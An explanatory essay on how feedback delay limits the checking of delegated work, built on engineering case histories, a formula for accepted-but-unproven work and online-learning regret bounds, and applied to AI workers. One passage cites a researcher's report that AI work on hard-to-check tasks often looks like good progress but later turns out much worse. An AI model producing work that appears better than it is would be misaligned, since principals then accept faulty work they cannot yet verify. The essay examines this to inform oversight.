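# How feedback delay limits the checking of delegated work

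## What feedback delay is and why it matters when work is delegated

Feedback delay is the time between an action and usable evidence of its quality. All work involves some delay, but it becomes an oversight problem when work is delegated, because the evidence usually doesn't exist yet when someone has to accept the work, pay for it and decide whether to order more.

Suppose a county hires an engineering firm to design a road bridge that should last 75 years. The firm delivers drawings and calculations, and a reviewing engineer finds nothing wrong with them. On opening day, loaded lorries cross, the deck bends as much as the calculations predicted, and the county pays. But one drainage detail lets salty meltwater collect against the end of a steel girder, and the steel thins out of sight every winter. An inspector sees rust stains in year 14, and a year later another firm traces the rust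 to the drainage detail. By then the first firm has used the same detail on thirty more bridges.

The county in this example is the principal, the person or body that delegates work and answers for the result. The firm is the worker, whoever does the delegated work, human or AI. The final result is the outcome the principal cares about, here a bridge that stands for 75 years. How much the deck bends on opening day is an early sign (or surrogate), something measured soon and used to predict the final result. The reviewing engineer did an inspection, which means judging the work itself, its reasoning or design, without waiting for the final result.

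The drainage detail is a latent defect, a fault present at delivery that shows only later. Contracts make exceptions for such faults. Under a US Army truck contract that came before the ASBCA, the board that hears American military contract disputes, the buyer's acceptance was final except for latent defects, fraud and a few similar grounds. The exception gives the buyer a claim once somebody has found the defect, but it doesn't help anyone find the defect sooner.

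### The four parts of the delay

The fourteen or fifteen years in the bridge example consist of four stretches of time:

1. the time until the work is used under the conditions that matter (the first winter of heavy salting);
2. the time until the fault has an effect (years of corrosion);
3. the time until someone notices the effect (the inspector's visit in year 14);
4. the time until someone traces the effect to its cause (the investigation that ends in year 15).

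The feedback delay includes the time it takes to trace a problem to its cause, because the evidence isn't usable until then. If nobody can explain a rust stain on one bridge, the county has no reason to look at the other thirty.

Computer engineers have terms for much of this. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues called a fault dormant until some input or condition activates it. An active fault produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure follows only if the error affects the service that users receive. Many errors never do, because the system overwrites the wrong state or never needs it. An undetected error is latent. A fault is elusive when engineers cannot reliably reproduce the conditions that activate it, and Avižienis and colleagues held that most faults left in large, complex software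 are elusive.

A documented software case unfolded over a much shorter period than the bridge. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a change a human contributor made to Pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. The change made Pytest recognise a virtual environment, a self-contained Python installation, by looking for Python's standard marker file. It came with tests and passed review. But environments made with conda, a package manager, did not contain that file, so Pytest mistakenly began to collect test files from packages installed in them. Users had reported substantial breakage by day 23, and a second change repaired it on day 25.

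So 23 of the 25 days passed before the reports had come in, and tracing and repair took two. Longer cases seem to follow the same pattern. Patel and colleagues collected 212 pairs from 35 open-source projects, each consisting of a change that introduced a fault and the later repair. The median gap was 88 days, the mean 158 and the longest 1,215, or over three years. In the issue tracker of one large project, Django, they found a median of only 5.3 days from report to fix. One project is only a rough guide to 35, but the comparison suggests that most of the delay comes before anyone reports the fault.

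These gaps are probably shorter than the real ones, because the collection leaves out faults that were very slow to surface or hard to find or reproduce. It holds only faults that maintainers found and fixed, that the researchers could reproduce by running tests, and whose two changes were both made between 2021 and 2026.

More effort shortens some parts of the delay much more than others. It most directly speeds up noticing and tracing faults, because a principal can pay for more frequent inspections, automatic monitoring, better records and more investigators. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks without a person directing each step), names detection delay and attribution error as what to measure when a diagnosis depends on missing causal information. Even these parts of the delay can be shortened only so far, because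 many faults raise no alarm. In 129 of the 212 software cases, the program returned a wrong answer instead of stopping with an error.

Extra effort can shorten the wait for the right conditions only if someone can guess what those conditions are. Anyone who had tried the new Pytest in a conda environment could have found the fault on day 0. Guessing is the hard part, at least for current AI agents. When Patel and colleagues described the later fault to five AI models, the models repaired it in 91.2% of cases on average. Given only the original task, the same models completed it and also avoided the fault in 19.9% of cases. Adding a review step after the work helped somewhat. It raised the best model, Claude Opus 5, from 24.5% to 35.9% on doing both, while the share of original tasks it completed fell from 77.8% to 68.4%.

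The time a fault takes to have its effect is often the hardest part of the delay to shorten, since it may depend on a physical, biological or social process, such as the corrosion of steel, that adding inspectors does not speed up.

### The unproven stock

Accepted work does not sit in a warehouse while the evidence accumulates. People drive over it, or build on it. If a principal accepts *r* pieces of work a month and evidence about each piece takes *D* months to arrive, then after the first *D* months the amount of accepted work in use whose quality is not yet known settles at

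unproven stock = *r* × *D*.

The same relation gives the number of customers in a shop from the rate at which they enter and the average time they stay. It holds when *r* and *D* are roughly steady, and *D* can be an average. If a fraction *p* of the pieces is faulty, the stock contains on average *p* × *r* × *D* faulty pieces that nobody has identified yet.

A principal who accepts 200 pieces of work a month and waits 36 months for evidence about each one has a stock of 7,200 unproven pieces. At a fault rate of 2%, 144 of them are faulty. If the monthly volume rises tenfold and nothing else changes, the stock grows to 72,000 pieces, of which 1,440 are faulty. The table also shows two attempts to fix this.

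| Case | *r* (per month) | *D* (months) | *p* | Unproven stock | Faulty pieces in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 36 | 2% | 7,200 | 144 |
| Ten times the volume | 2,000 | 36 | 2% | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| Ten times the volume, and a third of the delay removed | 2,000 | 24 | 2% | 48,000 | 960 |
| Ten times the volume, and a tenth of the fault rate | 2,000 | 36 | 0.2% | 72,000 | 144 |

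To bring the stock back to 7,200 only by shortening the delay, the principal would have to cut it from 36 months to 3.6. A better worker would bring the number of faulty pieces back to 144, but the principal cannot confirm that the worker is better until the evidence arrives. A fault rate measured today describes work accepted three years ago, perhaps from a different worker. If the work is done by AI, it almost certainly came from a different model. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, added five successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to the public chart on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

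The figure of 144 is also only an average, and the actual number can be far from it when pieces share a cause of failure, as the thirty bridges did. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises this concern about AI workers, whose outputs may be more correlated than those of comparable humans because they share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training processes. A principal with 7,200 pieces from one model might have almost no faulty ones, or thousands with the same fault.

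*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) counted something close to such a stock in real code. It followed 464,900 issues that AI-written changes had introduced into software projects and found 105,364 of them, or 22.7%, still in the latest version, including some introduced more than nine months earlier. The count includes "code smells", awkward structure that may never cause a failure. The length of a study also affects how many faults it can find. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 proposed code changes, 33,596 of them from five commercial AI agents and the rest from humans, and followed each accepted change for 90 days. The median gap in the collection of Patel and colleagues was 88 days, so a 90-day window would miss nearly half of such faults.

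AI can raise *r* much faster than it shortens *D*, because the two depend on different things. Volume depends on the speed and number of workers. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete successfully, and a principal can run many copies at once. For *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), Petridis, Liu and colleagues asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a long project. The professionals tended to treat an AI's capacity as close to unlimited, and some planned for several competing agents in parallel. Volume also depends on how quickly people accept work. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, commonly evaluated only the visible result. One described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else and coming back only to inspect what it had built.

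The delay depends on winters, loads, users and rare events, and a faster worker does not speed up any of these. AI can help with noticing and tracing by reading logs or sensor data that no human has time to read. If those two parts make up 12 of the 36 months and AI removes them completely, as in the third row of the table, the stock still grows to nearly seven times its starting size.

A fair objection is that some kinds of work meet the right conditions sooner when more people use them. A program that a million people install this week will run into most of its rare conditions this week. *D* may fall a good deal as use of such work spreads, so the argument is much stronger for bridges than for popular apps. The argument also rests on reasoning about mechanism, and nobody seems to have measured *r* and *D* together in one organisation while AI took over the work.

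### Hard to judge now, hard to judge ever, and slow to do

Feedback delay, which people often confuse with two other difficulties, affects work that is hard to judge now but will be easy to judge later. For example, nobody can score a forecast of a city's 2036 population until 2036, when anybody can. The same is true of bridges and most code, which become easier to judge as evidence arrives. The formula gives the amount of work still waiting for that evidence.

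Other work stays hard to judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make superhuman AI safe. It warns that parts of this research are "fuzzy tasks", which may involve arguments that humans cannot evaluate. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the extreme of such work, where experts often disagree, no program can verify the work, and checking it may not be much easier than doing it. Two years of waiting need not settle whether a research agenda was sound. For such work, *D* in the formula has no finite value, so the stock never levels off. At 200 pieces a month, it reaches 24,000 after ten years and keeps growing.

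When work is delivered, the principal may be unable to tell which of these two situations applies. The same Redwood Research essay gives an example that turned out to be the milder one, in which the evidence comes late. Its author writes that work with AI on hard-to-check tasks often feels like good progress until he later realises that it went much less well. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his own, but thinks it very likely that similar behaviour will persist on tasks that are very difficult to check.

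Feedback delay is also separate from how long the work takes to do. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take months of computing, but one multiplication confirms the answer. The drainage detail on the bridge may have taken an afternoon to draw, but it took fifteen years to find out whether it worked. Long jobs also delay feedback on the instructions. Petridis and colleagues point out that when an AI's results arrive only after hours or days, it becomes impractical to keep trying a prompt and adjusting it. That wait ends when the work is delivered, whereas the bridge's fifteen-year wait began at that point.

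The distinction matters when interpreting the "time horizon", a widely quoted measure of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures how much work a task contains. METR uses self-contained tasks with clear success criteria that a computer can score automatically, so the feedback delay is close to zero by design. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that the collection had about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours long. A longer time horizon therefore means that an AI can take on bigger pieces of work, but it does not measure how long anyone must wait to learn whether that work was good.

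A time horizon of a given number of hours does not mean that a principal can safely hand over every task of that length. METR (2026) warned against that reading in a January note on the measure's limitations, because some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is poor need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. A 98% success rate is equivalent to the 2% fault rate in the worked example, which left 144 faulty pieces in use at the original volume and 1,440 at ten times that volume.

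## Design failures that took years to appear

The bridge with the bad drainage detail was invented, but official inquiries and research papers describe many real latent defects. The table covers four, in an airliner, a bridge, a drug and a piece of software. Each was in daily use before anyone understood what was wrong with it.

| Case | Accepted | Fault discovered | What revealed it | Harm in the meantime | Could a competent check at delivery have found it? |
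|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland Comet airliner | Certified early in 1952, passenger service from 2 May 1952 | Summer 1954 | Two crashes, then a test of a whole cabin in a water tank | 56 deaths | Yes, but nobody then saw a need for that test |
| I-35W bridge, Minneapolis | Plans approved 18 June 1965, opened 1967 | After the collapse of 1 August 2007 | The collapse | 13 deaths, 145 people injured | Yes, with a calculation the designers knew how to do |
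| Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug given in pregnancy | US approval for this use in 1947 | Lack of benefit in 1953, link to cancer in 1971 | A controlled trial, then a cluster of rare cancers | Cancers and fertility problems in people exposed before birth | The lack of benefit, yes; the cancer, no |
| Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL | Code accepted 31 December 2011, released March 2012 | Made public 7 April 2014 | A review of the code and a testing tool, separately | Unknown, because attacks left no trace in ordinary logs | Yes, by comparing the code with the published standard |

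### The Comet and the test that misled its makers

De Havilland, a British aircraft maker, began designing the Comet in September 1946. The airline BOAC and the Minister of Supply ordered it in January 1947, two and a half years before a prototype flew, and in May 1952 it became the first jet airliner to enter scheduled passenger service. To be profitable, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so the difference between the pressure inside and outside its cabin was about 50% greater than usual. The cabin was pressurised and depressurised on every flight. Metal that can bear a steady load may break under a smaller load that is applied and removed thousands of times, which engineers call fatigue.

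According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland knew it was going beyond previous experience and exceeded every country's requirements for cabin strength. British rules required a cabin designed to withstand twice its working pressure, but de Havilland designed for two and a half times and tested to twice. Both the company and the Air Registration Board, which handled airworthiness for the government, believed that a cabin that survived double pressure undamaged would not fail by fatigue in service. Engineers did not begin to see that surviving double pressure might not be enough until around the middle of 1952, when the Comet was already carrying passengers.

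In July 1953 De Havilland began to test the Comet for fatigue directly, by repeatedly applying the working pressure to the front section of a cabin. By September the section had withstood 18,000 cycles, and then the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The margin looked ample, because De Havilland was aiming for about 10,000 flights from each aircraft and no Comet had made more than about 800 when the test began.

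On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights. BOAC suspended its Comet services, and a committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board reviewed the possible causes. Its members thought fire the most likely. They considered fatigue mainly in the wings, where a test aircraft had recently developed cracks. De Havilland's designers still believed the 18,000 test cycles removed any doubt about the cabin. The committee's work led to a long list of modifications, which the chairman of the Air Registration Board told the minister would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Comets returned to service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet, which had made only 900 flights, crashed near Naples, killing all 21 people on board.

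The government withdrew the Comet's certificate and gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the state research centre at Farnborough. On 18 April, its director decided to test a complete cabin for fatigue. Engineers put a Comet that had already made 1,230 flights into a tank and filled both the cabin and the tank with water. For each simulated flight, they pumped extra water into the cabin until it reached flight pressure, then let it out. The US Federal Aviation Administration's page *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that water made the test safer because it compresses much less than air. A cabin full of compressed air would have burst like a 500 lb bomb and destroyed the evidence of where the split began. After 1,830 simulated flights, or 3,060 flights in all, the cabin split open from the corner of a window.

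The company's own test section had lasted about six times as long. The court found that this was at least partly because earlier strength tests had made the section more resistant to fatigue. De Havilland had twice taken it to double the working pressure, and nearly twenty times to pressures between the two. These tests permanently stretched the most highly stressed metal, around the window corners, by an amount too small to see. The stretching relieved the stress there, so ordinary pressure afterwards put less strain on those corners than it did in a new aircraft. A stiff bulkhead, fitted to close the open end of the section, was also rather near the windows and may have changed the stresses around them.

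Even a fresh specimen would have been weak evidence, because an engineer cannot tell from a single test where the specimen falls in the range of fatigue lives for its design. In the RAE's experience, the fatigue lives of nominally identical structures under high stress vary by a factor of at least nine. If the section that lasted 18,000 cycles was one of the strongest, the weakest cabin of the same design could fail at about 2,000 from this variation alone.

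The tools to find the fault existed in 1952, but a check that met the standards of the time could still miss it. Engineers already tested pressure cabins and boilers by filling them with water, and they could measure stress with strain gauges fixed to the metal. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 lb per square inch near the window corners, averaged over two or three inches of skin. RAE's gauges pointed to about 43,000 at the edge, in an alloy that breaks at about 65,000. The company had followed good practice for the time, and the court found no negligence by anyone. Walker, who had led the RAE's structures department during the investigation, still presented it as news in *Pressure‐cabin Fatigue* (1956) that the fatigue life of cabins could be more critical than people had generally supposed.

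The tank also shows that a principal can sometimes shorten the time a fault takes to have its effect, which seems the hardest part of the delay to shorten. The test aircraft had flown 3,521 hours on BOAC services before it reached Farnborough, and the tank then simulated more flights in one summer than the aircraft had previously made. This works only when someone knows which stress to repeat, and even then the result can be badly wrong, as the 1953 test shows.

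The time spent tracing the cause was the harmful part of the delay, because the second crash happened after everyone knew that something was wrong but before anyone knew what it was. Investigators never finished tracing the cause of the Naples crash. The minister told the House of Commons that the court could give no definite answer because nobody could salvage the wreckage, although the circumstances closely resembled those at Elba (Hansard, 1955).

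### The I-35W bridge and the calculation nobody made

Existing science was enough to find the fault in the I-35W bridge. The bridge carried eight lanes of an interstate highway over the Mississippi in Minneapolis. Its main span was a steel truss, a framework of beams arranged in triangles, and flat steel "gusset plates" held the ends of the beams together at each of 112 joints. The engineering firm Sverdrup & Parcel designed the bridge, and the state approved the plans in June 1965.

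According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008), 24 of the plates were half an inch thick and should have been about an inch. After the collapse, federal engineers compared the greatest stress that the design loads would put on each plate with the stress the rules allowed. In those 24 plates, the stress from shear, the force that tends to slide one part of a plate past another, was more than twice the allowed amount.

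Investigators looked for the calculations behind the half-inch thickness of the plates. The firm's successor and the state still had 641 pages of checked calculations for the bridge, but none covered the plates of the main truss. A former employee had kept some unchecked sheets from the preliminary design. These included the forces from the top and bottom beams but left out the forces from the diagonal beams, which were larger at the weakest joints. Yet the same firm had done the full calculation correctly for the smaller trusses under the road deck. The NTSB concluded that the designers knew how to size the plates but had not made the calculation.

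In the firm's review process, engineers checked each calculation, checked it again against the original and then rechecked it. Apart from the main truss connections, later investigators found no significant deficiency in the design of the truss section. But the process did not ensure that every necessary calculation existed, so reviewers could find every calculation correct and still approve an incomplete design. State and federal officials also reviewed the plans without catching the omission.

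The drawings contained one clue that a reviewer could have spotted without knowing the forces. The design standard required a stiffener on any unsupported edge longer than 48 times the plate's thickness, or 24 inches for a half-inch plate. At the joints where the collapse began, that edge measured 30 inches. The NTSB judged that a stiffener would not have prevented the collapse, but a reviewer who noticed the violation would have had a reason to ask how the firm had designed the plate.

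Computer models of the bridge suggest that parts of the plates were already beyond their yield stress, the point at which steel deforms permanently, under the weight of the bridge alone. The designers' standard was meant to keep them below 55% of that stress even with traffic. The bridge stood for forty years because the surrounding steel, still below its yield stress, held the overstressed areas in place. During that time the load grew as a 1977 renovation thickened the concrete deck, a 1998 renovation added heavier barriers, and daily traffic rose from 60,600 vehicles in 1976 to 141,000 in 2004. On the afternoon of 1 August 2007, a repair crew placed equipment, sand and gravel on the bridge near the weakest joints. About three and a half hours later, the main span fell into the river with rush-hour traffic on it.

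The state could therefore infer very little about the bridge's remaining safety margin from the forty years it had stood. A principal who checked only whether the bridge was standing would have seen only success until 6:05 that evening.

Better evidence had been available for at least eight years before the collapse. Photographs from 1999 and 2003 show gusset plates at the critical joints visibly bowed, by about 0.6 inches. Models with bowed plates failed at a lower load than models with flat ones. But inspectors had little guidance on distorted plates, and officials generally left gusset plates out when they calculated how much load a bridge could carry. Inspectors had found cracks and corrosion, and the state had commissioned a university study of fatigue, but neither the cracks nor the corrosion contributed to the collapse. For decades, inspectors repeated the designers' omission by concentrating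 on the beams and assuming the plates were sound.

The NTSB report also describes deficient gusset plates on other bridges in Minnesota and Ohio, so the problem went beyond one firm's oversight. In January 2008, before finishing its investigation, the Board asked the federal government to have owners of similar bridges check every structural element, including the plates, whenever they planned changes that might add significant stress.

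### DES and an answer that doctors ignored

From the 1940s, American doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, because they believed it prevented miscarriage. William Dieckmann and colleagues tested this at a Chicago hospital and published the results in 1953 in *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol During Pregnancy Have Therapeutic Value?* They gave DES to about 840 women and a placebo to about 800, and the women on DES had no fewer miscarriages. The trial measured the outcome that doctors and patients cared about, rather than relying on early signs as some drug trials do. It answered the question within a few years, but many doctors went on prescribing DES.

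*Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, a 1971 paper by Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer, described eight patients in Boston with a cancer that doctors had rarely seen in young women. The researchers compared each patient with four other women born at about the same time. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the 32 comparison women's mothers had. Later that year the US drug regulator warned against using DES in pregnancy.

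DES had two faults, and the checks available in 1953 could reveal only one. The other was that it caused a cancer in some of the daughters about fifteen or twenty years later, which no measurement of the pregnancies could have revealed. Even a twenty-year follow-up of the Chicago families would probably have found no cases. Later estimates put the risk at about one in a thousand exposed daughters, so if the 840 treated women had about 400 daughters, the expected number of cases was 0.4. Doctors noticed the disease only because it was so rare at that age that eight cases looked strange. They might never have noticed the same number of extra cases of a common cancer.

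Stopping the treatment once Dieckmann and colleagues had shown no benefit would have prevented most of the harm that followed the trial, even if the principal had not foreseen the cancer. People exposed over the next eighteen years would have been spared every harm the drug did, including harms that nobody had yet imagined. This is why it is useful to act on the first fault to surface, even when it looks harmless.

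### Heartbleed and the missing length check

OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. On the last day of 2011, its maintainers accepted a new feature called the heartbeat, in which one computer sends another a short message and asks for it back to confirm that the connection is still open. The request includes the message's length, but the new code never checked that length against the message that had arrived. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and get back the byte followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

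The published standard for the heartbeat required programs to discard any request whose stated length was too large. The code omitted this check, although its programmer had co-written the standard and another developer reviewed the change before it went in. A reviewer comparing the code with the standard could have found the omission in 2011. It went unnoticed for more than two years, until a Google engineer reading the code and a Finnish security company trying out a testing tool each found it at about the same time in spring 2014.

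The case also weakens the hope that wide use will expose faults quickly. Hundreds of thousands of web servers were running the faulty code, and it worked perfectly for every honest user because their software sent the true length of each message. The fault was activated only when someone deliberately sent a false length, and having more honest users did not make that more likely.

### Unknown faults and skipped checks

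People at the time had little reason to look for fatigue in the Comet's cabin or cancer in the daughters of women who took DES. An ordinary check could reveal the other faults, but somebody omitted it for the gusset plates and Heartbleed, and doctors ignored the evidence that DES was useless. Where a skipped check would have caught the fault, inspecting delegated work at delivery can in principle remove the whole feedback delay. If nobody knows what to look for, inspection gives false comfort, and the principal has to rely on tests that imitate long use or limit how much depends on the work before the evidence arrives.

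It can be hard to separate failures that a review could have caught from those that only time could reveal. The court that cleared de Havilland also recommended that designers make wider use of stress calculations and strain gauges, both of which already existed. Hindsight, in turn, makes the gap in the I-35W bridge file look easier to find than it was. After the collapse everyone knew which calculation was missing, but a reviewer in 1965 would have had to ask of every component whether the calculations covered it. That work is tedious but possible with a complete list of components, whereas no list drawn up in 1953 would have included cancers in the next generation.

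The Citicorp tower in New York was repaired in time because its structural engineer rechecked the design. The 59-storey building opened in 1977 on tall columns under the middle of each side rather than the corners. In 1978, after questions from a student, the engineer, William LeMessurier, recalculated the effect of winds striking the building diagonally. He had also learned that the builders had bolted joints he had designed to be welded. He concluded that a storm New York could expect about every sixteen years might bring the tower down if a power cut disabled the device that damped its swaying. Welders then strengthened the joints at night for several weeks. Most of the public learned of the problem only in 1995, when Joe Morgenstern's *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* appeared in the *New Yorker*.

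LeMessurier's analysis identified the suspected weakness about a year after the building opened, and nobody was hurt. He had advantages that few reviewers share: he knew the structure better than anyone, a specific question sent him back to it, and he had the standing to get it repaired. But because the building was repaired, its survival can't show whether he was right. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have since reassessed the wind loads with modern methods and doubted that diagonal winds were as dangerous as he thought. A principal who pays for a repair after an inspection often can't learn from the outcome whether it was needed.

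### How long software flaws last

The Comet, the bridge, DES and Heartbleed are well known because they went wrong. They can show how a fault stays hidden, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, since nobody has counted the comparable designs that had no such fault or had one that never mattered. Most hidden faults probably end less dramatically than these did, and those found quietly, as at Citicorp, are less likely to be recorded. The designers were all human, so we cannot infer from these cases whether AI workers leave the same kinds of faults, or faults that stay hidden as long.

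Software allows a better measurement because projects keep a dated record of every change. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated how long security flaws remained in large open-source projects before they were repaired. The average was around four years, ranging from about two in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, to about seven in OpenSSL. These times are much longer than the median of 88 days that Patel and colleagues found for the faults in their collection. One likely reason is that users run into ordinary faults and report them, while a security flaw like Heartbleed may cause no noticeable trouble until someone looks for it.

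Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. If the average lifetime is *L* years, the share of flaws still present after *t* years is

share remaining = e^(−*t*/*L*).

If flaw lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, about 8% of flaws last longer than ten years when the average lifetime is four years, and about 24% do at OpenSSL's average of seven. Under this distribution, a ten-year-old flaw is as likely to be found in the next year as a month-old one, with a chance of about 22% at the four-year average. Old code may well contain fewer flaws, but its age is no reason to worry less about any particular flaw that remains. Real lifetimes are probably longer, because the calculation can include only flaws that have been found.

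AI has begun to find some of the oldest flaws. In November 2024, Google's security team reported 26 previously unknown vulnerabilities found by test programs that a language model had written for open-source projects. The programs fed the projects huge numbers of odd inputs to see what broke. One vulnerability, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades. Google thought the existing test programs, which people had written, could not have reached it.

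This is direct evidence that AI can shorten the delay for work already in use, including work that human experts had examined many times. However, the setting was favourable, because a computer can run millions of tests an hour and monitoring software can detect at once when a program reads memory it should not. Nothing comparable exists for a drug whose effects take twenty years to appear. Anyone who can run such a search can also use the results to attack systems, so a faster search limits the harm only if the repair reaches users before the attack does.

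## How delay slows learning from results

While the faults described in the previous section stayed hidden, the people responsible kept making similar decisions. Learning theory gives a way to calculate how much harm such a delay does, at least in simplified problems.

Online learning studies how to make repeated choices while learning from their results. Suppose that in each round a principal gives one piece of work to one of several workers and suffers a loss between 0, for perfect work, and 1, for useless work. If the delay is *d* rounds, the principal sees the loss from round *t* at the end of round *t* + *d*. When *d* is 0, the result of each choice arrives before the next choice. Regret is the principal's total loss minus the loss from always using the worker who, in hindsight, was the best single choice. If the principal lost 250 in total and would have lost 200 with that worker, the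 regret is 50.

When feedback arrives without delay, known methods keep regret after *T* rounds to about √*T*, ignoring a constant factor and the effect of the number of workers. This holds whatever pattern the losses follow. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the regret per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the principal does about as well as someone who knew the best worker from the start.

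### The worst case

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, built on a method that Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich had published in 2002. It uses several learners who take turns:

1. With a delay of *d*, use *d* + 1 learners. If *d* = 99, the first learner chooses in rounds 1, 101, 201 and so on, the second in rounds 2, 102, 202, and so on up to the hundredth.
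2. The loss from round 1 arrives at the end of round 100, just in time for the first learner's next turn. Each learner therefore works as if there were no delay, but gets only *T*/(*d* + 1) rounds.
3. Each learner's regret is about √(*T*/(*d* + 1)).
4. Together, the learners' regret is at most about (*d* + 1) × √(*T*/(*d* + 1)) = √((*d* + 1)*T*).

The sum of the learners' regrets is at least the total regret, because no single choice for all *T* rounds can do better than the best choice for each learner's rounds.

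Over *T* = 1,000 rounds with no delay, regret is about 32. With a delay of 99 rounds, each of 100 learners gets ten rounds and has a regret of about 3.2, for a total of about 316. The largest possible loss is 1,000, so the delay raises regret from about 3% of the maximum to about 32%. With the same delay, it would take 100,000 rounds to bring regret back to about 3%.

No method can improve on this one's rate in the worst case, even though its learners never share what they have learned. Suppose the losses change only once every *d* + 1 rounds. The first result from each block of *d* + 1 rounds then arrives after the block is over. The learner in effect makes only *T*/(*d* + 1) separate decisions, and the possible loss from each is *d* + 1 times as large, which gives the same rate of √((*d* + 1)*T*).

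Here *d* counts pieces of work, not months, so it corresponds to the unproven stock. A principal who accepts *r* pieces a month for *M* months, with a delay of *D* months, has *d* ≈ *rD* and *T* = *rM*. The average regret is then about √(*D*/*M*), which does not depend on the volume *r*. With a delay of 36 months, average regret over ten years is about 55% of the maximum, whether the principal accepts 200 pieces a month or 2,000. In the worst case, accepting more work does not reduce the average regret per piece, and the total loss grows in proportion to the volume.

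### When old results stay relevant

In an adversarial problem, the losses can follow any pattern, including one an opponent designed to mislead the learner. In a stochastic problem, each worker's losses vary at random around a fixed average, so an old result is as informative as a new one. Joulani and colleagues found that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in stochastic ones.

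One method for stochastic problems keeps a queue of unused results for each worker. An ordinary learning method, designed for immediate results, picks the next worker to try. If that worker's queue contains a result, the learning method uses it and picks again. If the queue is empty, the principal keeps giving that worker work until a result arrives. The learning method therefore learns from the same kind of sequence as it would without delay. The extra loss comes from work given to worse workers while their earlier results are outstanding. For each worse worker, it is at most the average difference between that worker's loss and the best worker's, multiplied by the largest number of that worker's results outstanding at once.

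The table applies both results to 1,000 rounds. The last column assumes two workers, one of whom loses 0.1 more per piece on average.

| Delay (rounds) | Learners taking turns | Rounds for each | Worst-case regret | Most that delay adds in the stochastic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 32 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 100 | 10 | 316 | 9.9 |
| 499 | 500 | 2 | 707 | 49.9 |

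A firm that designs similar bridges for decades with the same methods is fairly close to the stochastic case. Work is closer to the adversarial case if the workers, their tools or the conditions keep changing. Few principals face an opponent who picks the worst possible sequence, so the worst-case column shows an upper limit on losses and is a poor forecast of ordinary ones.

A principal usually sees only how the chosen worker did, not how the others would have done. Joulani and colleagues could not prove that their bounds were the best possible for learners in that position. Later work settled much of this question for adversarial problems. *A Unified Analysis of Nonstochastic Delayed Feedback for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits, Linear Bandits* (van der Hoeven, Zierahn and colleagues, 2023) reports that with *K* options, *T* rounds and a fixed delay of *d* rounds, worst-case regret is of the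 order of √(*KT*) or √(*dT* log *K*), whichever is larger. The regret from seeing only one worker's results and the regret from delay therefore add instead of multiplying. With ten workers, 1,000 rounds and a delay of 99, the two terms are about 100 and 477. If the two effects multiplied, the figure would be about 1,500, which is more than the principal could lose in 1,000 rounds.

### Changing one's mind during the wait

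A more recent result explains where the cost of delay comes from. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, consider choices on a continuous scale, such as how to divide a budget among workers. They put the results in order of arrival and split the regret into two terms:

regret ≤ regret without delay + *G* × total drift.

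Drift is the distance between the learner's choice and the choice it would make just before the result arrives. *G* is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the choice. If a principal's plans change little during the wait, the delay adds little regret, but the plans also take longer to improve. With a suitable compromise, regret is at most a constant multiple of the sum of √*T* and the square root of the total delay. For 1,000 rounds with a delay of 99, that sum is roughly 340, close to the earlier 316.

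The formula also covers uneven delays. Suppose ten results out of 1,000 each arrive 500 rounds late and the others arrive immediately. The delays total 5,000, and the square root is about 71. Ryabchenko and colleagues show that the learner can do better by ignoring a few exceptionally late results, which in this case reduces the 71 to at most about ten.

That advice is sound only because the model caps the loss in any one round. If the ten late results are bridge collapses, ignoring them could be the principal's worst mistake. When performance is measured by regret, good choices in later rounds can outweigh a loss in one round, and the model always has a next round. Real losses can be irreversible. Nothing BOAC learned from the Comet crashes could bring back the people on board, and a company that fails because of one bad design has no later rounds to recover in.

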